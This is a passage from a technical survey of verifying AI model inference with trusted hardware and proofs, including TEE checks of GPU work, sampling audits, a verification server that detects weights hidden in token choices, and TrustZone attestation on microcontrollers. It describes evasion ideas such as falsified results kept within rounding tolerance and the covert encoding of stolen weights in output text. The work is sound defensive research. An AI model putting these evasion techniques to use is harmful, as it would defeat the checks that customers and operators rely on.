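| Task | Result checked | Time to check | Time to recompute in the TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a 6,000-token prompt | Exponentials | 0.12 s | 2.34 s |
| Reading a 6,000-token prompt | Weighted values | 0.036 s | 0.41 s |
| Writing one token after 10,000 others | Exponentials | 0.45 ms | 7.34 ms |
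| Writing one token after 10,000 others | Weighted values | 0.27 ms | 3.73 ms |

Across four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, each given a 6,000-token prompt, VeriAttn produced the first token 2.60 to 3.38 times as fast as the Slalom-style split and 3.14 to 5.19 times as fast as running the whole model in the TEE. The comparison didn't include a GPU without checking, so it doesn't show how much speed an operator would lose by adopting the system.

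The researchers also deliberately corrupted some of the GPU's results. VeriAttn caught all 1,000 corrupted runs for each of the four kinds of check in the table and didn't reject any of the 1,000 honest ones. This is good evidence that it catches random faults but weaker evidence that it catches a cheating operator. The test changed randomly chosen entries by at least 0.01, whereas an operator could look for many small errors that each stay within the tolerance but together change the answer. The researchers confirmed that honest runs chose the same tokens as ordinary inference, but they didn't test errors designed to stay just within the tolerance.

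### A check without a stored secret

Merbaum and colleagues' Maverick keeps the exact whole-number check but doesn't need a reusable s. It is designed for customers who check the work on their own computers, without a TEE.

Recomputing a few entries is the simplest way to check a matrix–vector product with little computation, but a customer who tested 31 of 8,192 outputs at random would find a single output falsified by the GPU less than 0.4% of the time. Maverick therefore applies an error-correcting code that turns the 8,192 outputs into 65,536 numbers, at least half of which change if any output is wrong. The chance that 31 random picks all miss the changed numbers is then at most 1 in 2³¹. The customer combines the picked numbers with random factors, compares the total with what it should be, and does all this twice.

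The customer needs an encoded copy of the weights to work out what the total should be. This copy contains no secrets, so anyone can make it in advance or verify it. The random picks have to stay hidden only until the GPU has committed to its answer.

On one processor thread, checking a product with a matrix of 16,384 by 16,384 weights took 3.95 milliseconds, while computing the product took 135.12 milliseconds. Encoding the matrix took over two minutes, but this is done only once.

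Maverick also uses finer scaling than Slalom. Each row of weights has its own scaling factor, and the customer's computer chooses a new one for every input so that no result can exceed the 31-bit prime. The non-linear steps still use floating-point numbers, so Merbaum and colleagues built them only from basic operations that give identical results on every machine. Otherwise the customer's laptop and the company's GPU might round differently, and honestly computed answers would fail the check. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, changed by at most 0.04% for two Qwen models and by 0.2% for a 400-billion-parameter version of Llama 4.

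A laptop without a separate GPU could receive and check 7 to 15 tokens per second from Llama 4, a model it could not have run itself. A desktop with a 16 GB GPU could check 24 to 33. These are some of the strongest results so far for checking the arithmetic of a very large model, and the method doesn't require trusting any chip maker.

However, the customer needs the encoded weights, so Maverick works only for models whose weights are public. If the company in the running example wants to keep its weights secret, the check has to run in an enclave on the company's own server. Maverick also requires heavy network traffic, with the server sending about 13.8 MB per generated token for Qwen3-32B. Moving that much data between a GPU and an enclave in the same machine would be much easier.

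An enclave could run Maverick's check without keeping a long-lived s that might leak. However, the check needs a lot of space, which Merbaum and colleagues call a key bottleneck. With the code used in their speed tests, the encoded copy has eight times as many numbers as the original. For 70 billion parameters at four bytes per number, the copy takes about 2.2 TB, more than twice the enclave memory of the largest two-processor SGX server. Most of it would have to stay outside the enclave, and the enclave would need to authenticate each piece it read.

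## What slow trusted hardware can afford to check

An enclave that checks a GPU is one example of a slow trusted processor checking the work of a fast untrusted one. Freivalds' check verifies matrix products with little computation. Methods that cover other computations, or that need no enclave, can take longer than having the trusted processor do all the work itself.

### An old chip that checks a new one

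In *Verifiable ASICs* (2016), Wahby, Howald and colleagues studied an extreme version of the arrangement. An ASIC is a chip designed for one task. Few countries can make the most advanced ones, so a government may have to order them from a foreign manufacturer, which could build in a hidden flaw. An older factory at home would be safer, but its chips would be far worse. The paper's example is India, whose manufacturing technology was 25 years behind the best and about 100 million times worse, measured by chip area multiplied by energy use.

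One proposal is to buy a fast chip abroad and have it prove every result to a slow chip made at home. The fast chip is the prover, and the slow chip is the verifier.

Zebra uses an interactive proof, in which the checker sends the prover a series of random challenges. A designer first writes the computation as layers of additions and multiplications modulo a prime. The checker then turns the prover's claim about the output into a claim about the layer before it, and so on back to the input, which the checker already has.

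Each step uses the sum-check protocol, which lets a prover convince a checker of the value of a long sum without the checker adding it up. For example, let g(x, y) = 2x + y + 3xy. The prover claims that g adds up to 9 over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1.

1. The prover adds the cases y = 0 and y = 1 together and sends the result as a formula in x, which is 7x + 1. The checker puts in 0 and 1 and gets 1 + 8 = 9, as claimed.
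2. The checker picks a random x, say 5. The formula gives 36, so the prover now has to defend the claim that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 36.
3. The prover sends g(5, y) as a formula in y, which is 16y + 10. Putting in 0 and 1 gives 10 + 26 = 36.
4. The checker picks a random y, say 4. The formula gives 74. The checker works out g(5, 4) for itself and also gets 74.

Suppose the prover had claimed a total of 10. The true formula doesn't give 10, so the prover would have to send a false one, such as 8x + 1. Two different straight lines meet at most once, and these two meet only at x = 0. If the random x is anything else, the prover is left with a new false claim, and its later claims will almost certainly stay false until the checker computes g and finds the mismatch.

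This saves nothing with two variables, but with 40 the sum has about a trillion terms and the protocol takes only 40 rounds. In Zebra, g combines one layer's wiring with the previous layer's values, so the last step produces new claims about that previous layer.

If the computation has d layers of G operations and |y| outputs, the soundness error is less than

(log₂|y| + 5d log₂G) / p,

where p is the prime and the logarithms are rounded up. With 20 layers of 16,384 operations and a prime of about 2⁶¹, a wrong output passes less than once in 10¹⁵ attempts, however much computing power the prover has.

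The researchers designed and simulated the circuits and estimated their performance, but didn't manufacture any chips. They assumed a trusted chip with 350-nanometre features and an untrusted one with 7-nanometre features. Smaller features make a chip faster and more efficient. On large number-theoretic transforms, which are related to the Fourier transform, the two chips together did 2 to 3 times better than the trusted chip alone. On several hundred parallel elliptic-curve multiplications, a common step in cryptography, they did about twice as well as the trusted chip alone. In the largest transform, the trusted chip used about 17,000 microjoules for its calculations and the untrusted chip about 150, even though the untrusted chip did far more arithmetic.

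Zebra outperformed the trusted chip alone only when that chip was more than a decade behind the untrusted one and the computation had tens of thousands of operations. This comparison left out the work of computing the numbers that the checker needs before each run, which describe the circuit's wiring at random points. Computing them takes about as long as running the computation. Zebra assumes that a trusted party prepares these numbers for many checkers at once and delivers them on an encrypted hard drive. At 10,000 runs per second, a 10-terabyte drive would hold enough for about a day.

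*Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing* (Wahby, Ji and colleagues, 2017), by a team that overlapped with Zebra's, called this a "preposterous assumption". The researchers included the preparation, as well as the prover and the checker, when they evaluated their own system, Giraffe. Giraffe runs many copies of one computation on different inputs, so it can prepare the wiring numbers once and use them for every copy. It matched the energy use of the trusted chip alone at about 30 copies, and with more copies it eventually used about 3 to 5 times less. It was less competitive once the researchers counted the cost of making the chips.

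The structure of a language model serving many requests suits Giraffe, because every request passes through the same layers, but size is the problem. Giraffe could handle about 100 million operations at a time, and a model with 70 billion parameters needs roughly 70 billion multiplications to produce one token.

### The break-even condition

Let N be the number of operations in the original computation. Producing the proof multiplies the untrusted chip's work by h, and checking the proof takes V operations. If the untrusted chip performs u operations per second and the trusted one performs t, using a proof is faster than running everything on the trusted chip when

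hN/u + V/t < N/t.

The following values are illustrative:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Original work, N | 10¹² operations |
| Proof overhead, h | 1,000 |
| Checking work, V | 10⁹ operations |
| Untrusted speed, u | 10¹³ operations per second |
| Trusted speed, t | 10⁹ operations per second |

The untrusted chip takes 10¹⁵/10¹³ = 100 seconds to produce the proof and the trusted chip takes 1 second to check it, for a total of 101 seconds. The trusted chip would need 1,000 seconds to do the computation alone, so the proof passes the break-even test. Passing only means that using a proof is faster than running the computation on the trusted chip. The untrusted chip could have done the same computation in 0.1 seconds without a proof.

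Multiplying the condition by t/N gives

h × (t/u) + V/N < 1.

The proof overhead must therefore be smaller than the speed ratio u/t. In the example the ratio is 10,000, so an overhead of 1,000 is well below the limit.

An enclave and a GPU are much closer in speed. In the audits by Schnabl and colleagues, the GPU was about 110 times as fast. That ratio is rough because the two ran different versions of the model, but a proof with an overhead of 1,000 would clearly fail the test, since running the whole model inside the enclave would be quicker. For chips, Wahby, Howald and colleagues similarly concluded that a customer who trusts an up-to-date processor is probably best off running the computation on it directly.

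The checking work V can also be too large. Researchers noted that a leading proof system of the time took at least 6 milliseconds to check any proof. An ordinary processor could do about 16 million operations in that time, and the system couldn't prove computations much larger than that.

Freivalds' check easily meets the condition because the GPU does no extra arithmetic (h = 1) and V is a small fraction of N. The condition matters less to a customer who has no trusted processor on which to run the model. That customer may accept a proof that takes a lot of computation, because the only alternative is to trust the company.

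### Four ways to check a whole model

The company in the running example could offer its customers any of these:

| Method | What the customer has to trust | Cost | Chance of missing a cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic proof | The mathematics and the proof software | About 1,000 times the original work, or more | Negligible |
| Lightweight statistical proof | That nobody can forge a convincing record of the computation | Milliseconds per proof | Low in experiments, but without a general proof |
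| Re-running a random sample | The enclave and the secrecy of the sample | One extra run per sampled answer | (1 − q)^m for m samples if a share q of answers is false |
| Whole model in a protected GPU | The makers of the processor and GPU, and a large body of software | About 3% to 15% of speed | None while the protection holds |

A cryptographic proof of inference is usually a zero-knowledge proof, so that the company can keep its weights secret. These proofs are slow because they add computationally intensive cryptographic operations to every elementary step. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli et al., 2026) puts the overhead at 1,000 times or more. It cites zkLLM, a 2024 system that took around 15 minutes to prove an inference by a 13-billion-parameter model. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang et al., 2026) specifies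 that this was the time for a single token. At that rate, a 400-token answer would take more than four days. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025), citing zkLLM and one 2025 system, puts the time at hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models on the scale of Llama 2.

Anchuri and colleagues' own method gives up certainty to save time. The company records the output of every neuron, which gives a trace of the computation. It then builds a Merkle tree by hashing the values, hashing those hashes together in groups, and repeating until one hash remains. Sending this final hash to the customer commits the company to the whole trace. The company can later reveal any single value along with the few hashes that link that value to the final hash.

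The customer picks a random output neuron and asks for its value and the values that feed into it. Using the promised model's weights, the customer checks that

a_j = φ(w_1j a_1 + w_2j a_2 + …),

where a_j is the neuron's value, the w's are its weights and φ is the non-linear function. The customer then picks one of the neurons that fed into it and repeats the check, layer by layer, back to the input. Picking isolated neurons worked badly in the researchers' experiments, because false traces usually went wrong only in the late layers. A path always passes through those layers and ends at an input that the company can't change.

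This cut the time to produce a proof from minutes to milliseconds. In tests with ResNet-18 image classifiers and Llama-2-7B, no trace from a model that behaved very differently passed. The researchers' attempts to forge traces, for example by using gradient descent to search for values that would fit a false output, also failed.

That is encouraging, but it is evidence only about particular attacks. The formal guarantee applies only when an operator substitutes a model that behaves very differently, so it offers little assurance against a quantised copy that gives nearly the same answers. The method also reveals some of the model's internal values. An enclave could help by doing the checks itself and releasing only the verdict.

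The same paper describes a protocol for two competing servers, at least one of which is honest. If they disagree, the customer searches for the first step at which their computations differ, halving the range each time. For a billion steps this takes about 30 rounds. A very slow trusted processor could then settle the dispute, because it would have to perform only that one small step.

Running the whole model on a protected GPU avoids both proofs and samples. The company loads the model in a protected virtual machine and runs the GPU in its confidential mode. The virtual machine and GPU encrypt the data that passes between them, and the customer checks an attestation from each. Cai and colleagues measured a slowdown on an H100 that is far smaller than the overhead of proving or repeating every answer.

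For a company that can rent the right GPUs, this is the cheapest way to cover every answer. But the customer has to trust much more code than a small checker contains, and anyone who can forge a GPU attestation, as a later section describes, can defeat the protection completely. The 140 GB of weights in the running example also don't fit on one 80 GB H100, so the protection has to extend across several GPUs. Jin, Zhang and colleagues note that large models routinely run across many machines with different kinds of accelerator, and that TEE support on accelerators is still inconsistent.

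### Re-running a random sample

If an enclave is too slow to repeat every answer, it can repeat a few. Suppose the company uses the smaller model for a share q of its answers. A randomly chosen answer is honest with probability 1 − q, so m independent choices are all honest with probability (1 − q)^m. The chance of picking at least one false answer is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^m.

If 1% of the answers are false, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one false answer, and a sample of 500 has a 99.3% chance. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that a sample of 460 is enough for a 99% chance. If one suspicious answer wouldn't convince the customer and they want to find 100, the required sample rises to 12,460.

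The formula doesn't depend on the total number of answers, so checking 500 is as informative about a million answers as about ten thousand. This is why sampling suits slow hardware. If the enclave takes 110 times as long as the GPU, re-running 500 answers in the enclave takes as long as producing 55,000 on the GPU, which is 5.5% of the time the GPU needs to produce a million.

Rare cheating is much harder to catch. If one answer in 10,000 is false, the customer needs to check about 46,000 randomly chosen answers for a 99% chance of finding a false one. A company that cheats to save money has little reason to cheat this rarely, because replacing one answer in 10,000 saves almost nothing. But even one false answer matters a great deal if it approves a fraudulent loan.

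The company must commit to its answers before anyone draws the sample. Otherwise it could wait to see the sample, run the 70-billion-parameter model on the chosen questions and hand over perfect records. A customer can prove which words arrived, but the company could still invent the intermediate results afterwards, so it should send a hash of those results with each answer.

The sample also has to be unpredictable. If the company could guess which questions would be checked, it would cheat only on the others. The customer can draw the random numbers, or the enclave can do so after receiving the hashes. Jin, Zhang and colleagues add that the timing of checks can also help the company cheat. If the customer starts checking while the work is still running, the company can see how often the enclave runs and may learn which parts it tends to examine. They recommend waiting until the company has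 committed to everything.

AFTUNE divides the model into blocks of neighbouring layers, so the enclave never has to hold all of it. The company stores the values that pass between blocks, along with their hashes. To check a block, the enclave loads the block's weights and recorded input, recomputes the output and compares it with the recorded one. Each block's output is also the next block's input, which links each check to the next.

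Suppose the company divides a model into eight blocks and the enclave checks one at random. A company that used the wrong weights throughout would probably fail the check. If it falsified only one block, it would escape detection seven times out of eight, but it would save little because it would still have to compute the other seven correctly. Sampling blocks therefore deters cheating to save money more than it deters cheating to change a particular answer.

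Most of AFTUNE's published measurements are of fine-tuning, in which a company trains an existing model further on a customer's data. Sampling works the same way, with blocks that span several training steps as well as several layers. Recording the evidence for Llama-3.1-8B lengthened training by 18% to 36%, depending on block size, and took 131 to 201 GB of storage per 2,048 training examples. Checking one block in a processor's TEE took 21 to 76 seconds. For ViT-Large, a much smaller image model, training entirely inside the TEE took 210.7 seconds instead of 6.8.

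The researchers calculated the chance of detecting several kinds of cheating on Llama-3.1-8B:

| What the company does | Share of blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skips half the training steps | 5% | 99.3% |
| Replaces every layer at one step | 20% | 87.3% |
| Replaces every layer at one step, with blocks half as deep | 20% | 98.0% |
| Changes 10% of the parameters at one step | 50% | 50.0% |

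Smaller blocks improve detection because the same change touches more of them, but they also require more hashing and storage.

### When honest machines disagree

All these figures assume that the enclave detects every false result it checks. If it detects only a share c of them, the detection probability falls to 1 − (1 − cq)^m. Missed false results are a real concern because floating-point rounding often causes an honest GPU and an honest enclave to produce slightly different numbers.

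Many language models use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps only eight significant binary digits, so 256 + 1 rounds to 256. If a machine rounds after every addition, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. The order in which a GPU adds numbers depends partly on how many requests it is processing together, so the same question can produce different numbers at busy and quiet times.

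The enclave therefore has to accept small differences, and a dishonest operator can try to keep its changes within the tolerance. Jin, Zhang and colleagues searched for the smallest changes to a model's intermediate values that would alter its output. With bfloat16, many of these changes were about as small as the rounding differences between honest runs, so no threshold could reliably separate the two. With 32-bit numbers, the rounding differences shrank by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and the attacks could be distinguished from them. The researchers consider 32 bits the minimum precision for checking inference.

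This requirement is awkward for a company that runs its models at 16 bits or fewer to save memory and time. They point out that an operator would rarely have time to work out such an attack while a customer waits for an answer, but they treat this as a practical obstacle, not a guarantee.

Even without rounding differences, comparing intermediate values does not show that the model chose the text. A language model produces a probability for every possible next token, and a separate step then picks one at random. Rinberg and colleagues warn that a provider could write arbitrary text and compute matching internal values afterwards. The company in the example could let the 8-billion-parameter model write the answer and then run the larger model over the finished text. Reading a text this way takes considerably less hardware time than writing it, because the model can process all the tokens at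 once. The recorded values would be genuine even though the smaller model had chosen the words.

### A verification server against weight theft

Rinberg and colleagues' method closes this gap by checking the choice of tokens. They designed it for a different problem, in which an attacker has taken over a company's inference server and wants to steal the model's weights. The server has to send out huge amounts of text, so the attacker could hide the weights in ordinary-looking answers by choosing certain words over others.

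The defence has three parts. A separate server logs every question and answer, along with the random seed, a number that determines all the random choices made in generating the answer. An isolated verification server re-runs a random sample of the logged questions on a trusted copy of the model. A security team then investigates significant discrepancies.

Running the same model with the same question and seed should produce the same token nearly every time. In experiments, rounding differences could change the choice for only about 2% of tokens. The verification server reads the question and the finished answer in one pass, which gives it the probabilities at every position. It then recreates the random noise from the seed and estimates how likely it is that small rounding differences could have led to the recorded token. An attacker who wants to avoid suspicion can hide information only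 where more than one token would be acceptable.

This score wrongly gave the worst possible rating to about 0.1% of honestly chosen tokens in one model. The researchers therefore also checked how highly the model ranked each suspicious token before adding the noise. An attacker could use a token among the top eight to send at most three bits, since 2³ = 8, compared with about 17 bits for a token from anywhere in a vocabulary of 150,000.

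The tests covered four models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts, with answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the method limited hidden information to less than 0.5% of the traffic, with a false-positive rate below 1%. If a company sends out 1,000 GB of text a day, stealing a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The 0.5% limit assumes the attacker makes perfect use of every acceptable token, so real theft would probably be slower. The tests didn't cover speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to accept or reject.

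The same idea works well against model substitution. Rinberg and colleagues cite parallel work in which a score of this kind distinguished a 4-bit copy from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Classifiers that Cai and colleagues trained on text alone did no better than chance at a similar task. The score does better because the seed lets a verifier compare the output with one particular answer rather than with typical answers.

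The weight-theft design assumes that the verification server runs its code faithfully, the logs are complete and tamper-proof, the attacker can't predict the sample or influence the seeds, and there are no side channels. These assumptions are reasonable for a company defending itself against an intruder. The company can put the verification server on separate machines under a separate team, or disconnect it from the network most of the time.

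They don't hold in the running example, where the company is the suspect and would also own the verification server. Rinberg and colleagues suggest a TEE as one way to make the server trustworthy, and mention that even an ordinary processor could be enough, since it handles only a sample. The customer could then check the server's attestation and the hash of the model it loaded. The customer would also have to take over the other trusted roles by recording the questions and answers, choosing which ones to re-run, and sending a fresh seed with each question so that the company can't try seeds until one suits it.

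## Verified inference on a TrustZone microcontroller

A server enclave checks a GPU's work because the enclave is too slow to do that work itself. The microcontrollers in cheap sensors often have a single core, which the Secure World and the Normal World take turns using, so a model runs at about the same speed in either. But these chips have little protected memory. In June 2026, Kiri and colleagues published VECODI, a system for proving which model produced a result on such a chip. Their test board had 192 KB of working memory for the Normal World and 64 KB for the Secure World. Their small image classifier took up 76 KB, more than the Secure World had.

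In the factory camera example described earlier, the manager wants to avoid the safety stoppages that the camera's model triggers. A safety inspector, the relying party, wants proof that the camera ran the approved model on what its sensor recorded. The company that trained the model wants to keep the weights secret.

### Three places to put the model

The camera could run everything in the Normal World. This is easy to build and leaves plenty of memory, but the manager could copy the weights, take the signing key and sign any result.

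Running everything in the Secure World would protect both the weights and the key. However, someone holding the device can read its flash memory, where it keeps data when the power is off. The device therefore has to store the model encrypted and decrypt it into secure memory, but the model takes up 76 KB and the secure memory holds only 64 KB. The Secure World would also have to contain the camera's driver and a neural-network library, so a new sensor might mean changing the most trusted software on the device. If the chip has a neural-network accelerator, the Normal World usually controls it.

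The remaining option is to split the model and run only its sensitive layers in the Secure World. This uses less secure memory, but the Secure World still needs inference code for those layers. Depending on where the model is split, the processor may also have to switch worlds many times for each image.

### What splitting a model hides

Much of the work on splitting models between the Secure World and the Normal World used phone-class hardware, which has a larger secure memory. *DarkneTZ* (Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2020) used a board with 16 MB. It is designed to prevent membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. A model's last layers reveal the most about membership, so DarkneTZ runs them in the Secure World and the earlier ones in the Normal World. With only the output layer protected, the attack did no better than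 guessing, and a prediction took about 3% more processor time.

DarkneTZ's protected layers get their input from the Normal World through shared memory, and the design has no check on that input. On the factory camera, the manager could save the earlier layers' output for an empty floor and supply it again for every picture. The last layers would process it correctly and report that nobody was near the press.

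*ShadowNet* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) keeps the weights secret in a different way. It runs the linear layers outside the Secure World, where a GPU can speed them up, but disguises the weights by multiplying them by secret numbers and adding random values. Suppose a weight is 3, the secret multiplier is 2 and the added value is 5. The GPU receives 2×3 + 5 = 11, and for an input of 4 it returns 44. The Secure World subtracts the 20 that came from the added value (4×5) and divides by 2 to get 12, which is 3×4.

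If the GPU returned 46, the Secure World would get 13 and continue with that value. Sun and colleagues state that they don't consider the integrity of the results, and say Slalom's check could add it. SOTER and TSQP, covered in an earlier section, include their own checks. But Kiri and colleagues compared four earlier TrustZone systems, including DarkneTZ and ShadowNet, and found that none let an outsider verify a result.

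Splitting doesn't hide the weights very well either. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) tested five kinds of split in *No Privacy Left Outside*, using DarkneTZ, ShadowNet and three other systems as examples. Companies often make a private model by training a public one further, so an attacker can start from the public model and add whatever weights the split leaves exposed. Copying attacks of this kind were 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate against split models as against a model entirely inside a TEE. Against an unprotected model they were 4.24 times as accurate, so the splits removed only a small part of the attacker's advantage. Membership inference also worked better against the split models than against fully protected ones, which casts doubt on DarkneTZ's more encouraging result.

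Researchers have repeatedly attacked and repaired schemes that disguise a model's weights. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) describes one attack, ArrowMatch, on systems that shuffle and scale their weights. The attack matches the disguised weights against those of a public model.

### How VECODI locks and lends memory

VECODI keeps the inference program in the Normal World's memory but prevents the Normal World from accessing it. It can do this because secure software on these chips can change memory labels while the device is running. The resulting environment, which Kiri and colleagues call Shangri-La, has more privileges than the Normal World and fewer than the Secure World.

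The company that trained the model, which the paper calls the provider, first bundles the camera driver, the inference library and the code that connects them into one program. It installs this program and the model in the Normal World, with the sensitive layers encrypted. In the Secure World it stores a hash that identifies the program and the model, the decryption key and its own public key. It also authorises a customer to run the model a limited number of times, because someone with unlimited runs could use the outputs to train a copy.

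A verified prediction then works like this:

1. The secure code hashes the installed program and model. If the hash doesn't match the stored one, it stops.
2. It labels their memory Secure, which locks out the Normal World, and decrypts the sensitive layers into another locked area.
3. The customer sends a signed request containing a run number and any settings for the program. The secure code checks the signature, that the run number is new and that the customer has runs left.
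4. The secure code disables interrupts, sets aside some memory for the program's temporary data and labels the program and model Non-secure. It then jumps to the program's fixed starting point.
5. The program reads the camera, runs the model and returns to the Secure World through an approved entry point.
6. The secure code erases the temporary data, locks the program and model again, records the run number and re-enables interrupts.
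7. It signs the program, the run number, the model's identity, the settings, the output and the provider's public key.

The inspector checks the signature and compares each item with the expected value. The inspector can also use the run number to confirm that the result is new, if they can learn the current number from a trusted source such as the provider. The inspector doesn't need to see the picture, which could matter if it shows workers' faces.

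The program's memory is accessible to the Normal World while the program runs. It is protected because the chip has one core and interrupts are off, so no Normal World code can run until the program finishes. VECODI also needs a board whose controller can block peripherals from accessing the program's memory. Because the program runs in the Non-secure state, it can't reach the Secure World's keys even if an attacker takes it over.

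In the published pseudocode, the secure code hashes the program before locking it and doesn't disable interrupts until step 4. Unless a real product blocks interrupts earlier, Normal World code could alter the program between the hash and the lock. A restart in the middle of a run can also leave decrypted weights in ordinary memory. Kiri and colleagues propose having the Secure World erase that memory at startup. This step should be mandatory because the manager can cut the power at any time.

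### The test on a board with 64 KB of secure memory

The board had an ARM Cortex-M33 processor running at 110 MHz. Kiri and colleagues planned to compare VECODI with a design that ran everything in the Secure World. They could count that design's lines of code, but they couldn't run it because the decrypted model didn't fit, so they loaded it into the Normal World for the timings.

| Measurement | Comparison design | Result for the comparison | Result for VECODI |
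|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted code | Everything in the Secure World | 34,865 lines | 1,523 lines |
| One prediction, picture stored in flash | Same design, moved to the Normal World | 1,160.93 ms | 1,161.76 ms |
| One prediction, picture from a camera | Same design, moved to the Normal World | 1,427.57 ms | 1,428.42 ms |

The replacement is reasonable for measuring speed, since both worlds use the same core. Locking and unlocking memory takes only 0.83 ms, or 0.07% of a run. VECODI can't be compared with a working Secure World version because there isn't one on this board.

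Signing the result took another 230 ms. Kiri and colleagues leave this out of the overhead because the comparison design would have to sign its results too. That is fair when comparing two secure designs, but if a manufacturer's cameras currently send unsigned results, the signature alone would make each prediction take about 20% longer. Preparing the program and model, which the device could do once per session, took a further 77 ms, and updating the customer's permission took 457 ms.

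The reduction in trusted code is also less complete than it looks. Most of the 34,865 lines belong to the inference library, which VECODI moves out of the Secure World but still uses. The signing key and the software updater no longer depend on that library, but the inspector still does, because an error in the library would produce a wrong answer with a valid signature. The count of 1,523 lines also appears to exclude the open-source firmware that VECODI extends and relies on for cryptography.

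In the test, VECODI encrypted only the last three layers, about half of the model. The exposed half could help somebody copy the model, as exposed parts of models did in Zhang, Gong and colleagues' experiments. VECODI can also encrypt the whole model, but this uses more Normal World memory.

Kiri and colleagues then tried one attack of each type they had considered. The hardware blocked Normal World code from reading the decrypted layers or overwriting the locked program. The secure code rejected a repeated request, a request made after the customer had no runs left, and one with a forged model identity. These tests confirm that the intended checks work, but they are weaker evidence of security against a skilled attacker, who would look for mistakes in the secure code or its handling of interrupts.

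### A device that can't be interrupted

VECODI blocks interrupts for most of a run, and a run takes over a second. If the press's emergency-stop button sends its signal to the same chip, the chip won't respond until the model has finished.

Blocking interrupts also makes the device lose track of time. Small real-time operating systems, which run tasks to strict deadlines, usually keep time by counting a regular interrupt called a tick. If several ticks occur while interrupts are off, the chip remembers only one. Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving Conflicts Between RTOS Timekeeping and Uninterruptable Trusted Computing*, give the number of lost ticks as

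⌊(φ + A)/T⌋ − 1, or zero if this is negative,

where T is the time between ticks, A is the length of the interruption, φ is the time since the last tick, and the brackets mean rounding down. With a tick every millisecond, blocking interrupts for one second loses 999 ticks, so the device's clock falls almost a second behind.

Even a short interruption can have serious effects. In a motor-control test, blocking ticks for 19 ms made the controller miss a regular update, and the motor's position was off by as much as 3.21 degrees. To fix this, the researchers have the Secure World count the missed ticks and correct the operating system's records before handing back control. This took 118 lines of code for FreeRTOS, a widely used real-time operating system, and eliminated the drift. But they point out that it doesn't help when the schedule is impossible to meet. The emergency stop would still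 be late even if the clock were right.

It would be better to allow interrupts and still prove that the program ran correctly. Proofs of execution for small devices have gradually moved in this direction. De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2019) presented the system now known as APEX in *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices*. It is designed for chips even simpler than the one in VECODI's test, and adds a small circuit that controls a one-bit flag no software can change. The flag is 1 only if the program ran from its first instruction to its last without interruption, and nothing else changed its code, data or output. The researchers used automated tools to prove that the circuit follows these rules. However, existing chips don't contain the circuit, and any interrupt invalidates the proof.

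Caulfield, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes (2022), in *ASAP*, relaxed that rule for interrupts that belong to the program itself. Their example is a syringe pump that sleeps during an injection and needs a timer to wake it, or a patient's "cancel" button to stop it. ASAP puts the code that handles these interrupts inside the protected program and also protects the table the processor uses to find that code. Kiri and colleagues suggest extending VECODI this way, which would let the model's program respond to its own sensor. An interrupt from any other program would still invalidate the proof.

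*Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2025) presents PEARTS, which allows other programs to interrupt the proven program as well. It runs on the same model of board as VECODI, alongside an unmodified copy of FreeRTOS. Whenever another task takes over, secure code locks the proven program's memory and records the time. The signed report lists every switch between tasks and every attempt to interfere, so the relying party can reject a run that was tampered with or delayed for too long.

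PEARTS made eight small programs, including a GPS parser, 10.6% to 19.8% slower with one task running. With eight competing tasks, the slowdown reached 26.8% for one program. None of the programs was a neural network, but the results suggest that a camera could prove its predictions and still respond to a stop button.

PEARTS can't simply replace VECODI's method, because PEARTS doesn't keep data secret. If another task tries to use the locked memory, PEARTS records the attempt and then unlocks the memory, in case the task is urgent. The inspector would learn about the interference, but the manager would have the weights. A combined system would have to keep the memory locked, and its designers would need to make sure that no urgent task depended on using it.

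### Bugs, provisioning and physical access

As with an SGX quote, a valid signature from VECODI doesn't rule out a hijacked program. A crafted picture might trigger a memory error in the camera driver and let an attacker choose the output that the secure code signs. The hijacked program could also copy the decrypted weights into ordinary memory. Kiri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee correct inference in this case, only that the Secure World stays safe. *Tiny-CFA* (2020) identifies the same gap in APEX and extends APEX to attest the path a program takes as it runs, which could reveal a hijacking.

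The test model was also tiny: at one byte per parameter, its 76 KB holds about 78,000 parameters, roughly a millionth of the 70 billion in the language model from the earlier sections. VECODI avoids the limit on secure memory, but the model still has to fit in the microcontroller's flash, and its encrypted layers have to fit in the Normal World's 192 KB once decrypted. The design suits a sensor that recognises a person or an abnormal heartbeat.

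The scheme also depends on honest provisioning. The provider chooses the program, the model and the hash that the Secure World stores, and Kiri and colleagues assume that the provider has no reason to cheat. In their test, they installed the program by hand to stand in for a secure factory process. Their assumption is reasonable for the factory camera, where the inspector distrusts the manager but not the company that supplied the model. It doesn't hold for the company selling access to a language model, because that company is the provider and the inspector distrusts it. An inspector who distrusts the provider would have to examine the program and the model before installation, and also trust whoever installed the secure firmware and the device's signing key.

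VECODI's threat model covers an attacker who reads the flash memory, but excludes side channels, deliberately induced faults and hardware changes. An operator who owns the device can attempt all of these, and a later section describes glitching attacks on this kind of chip. Some physical attacks take very little skill. The camera in the test sent its pictures to the board over a serial connection, so a manager with a similar device could replace the camera with a laptop that sends pictures of an empty floor. VECODI would run the right model on those pictures and sign the result.

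## Checking an AI agent's outputs and actions from an enclave

The checks in earlier sections show that a particular model ran correctly on a particular input, but not that its answer was acceptable. This gap matters more when the model is part of an agent, a program that lets a language model act through tools such as email, databases and payment services. Each request to a tool is called a tool call.

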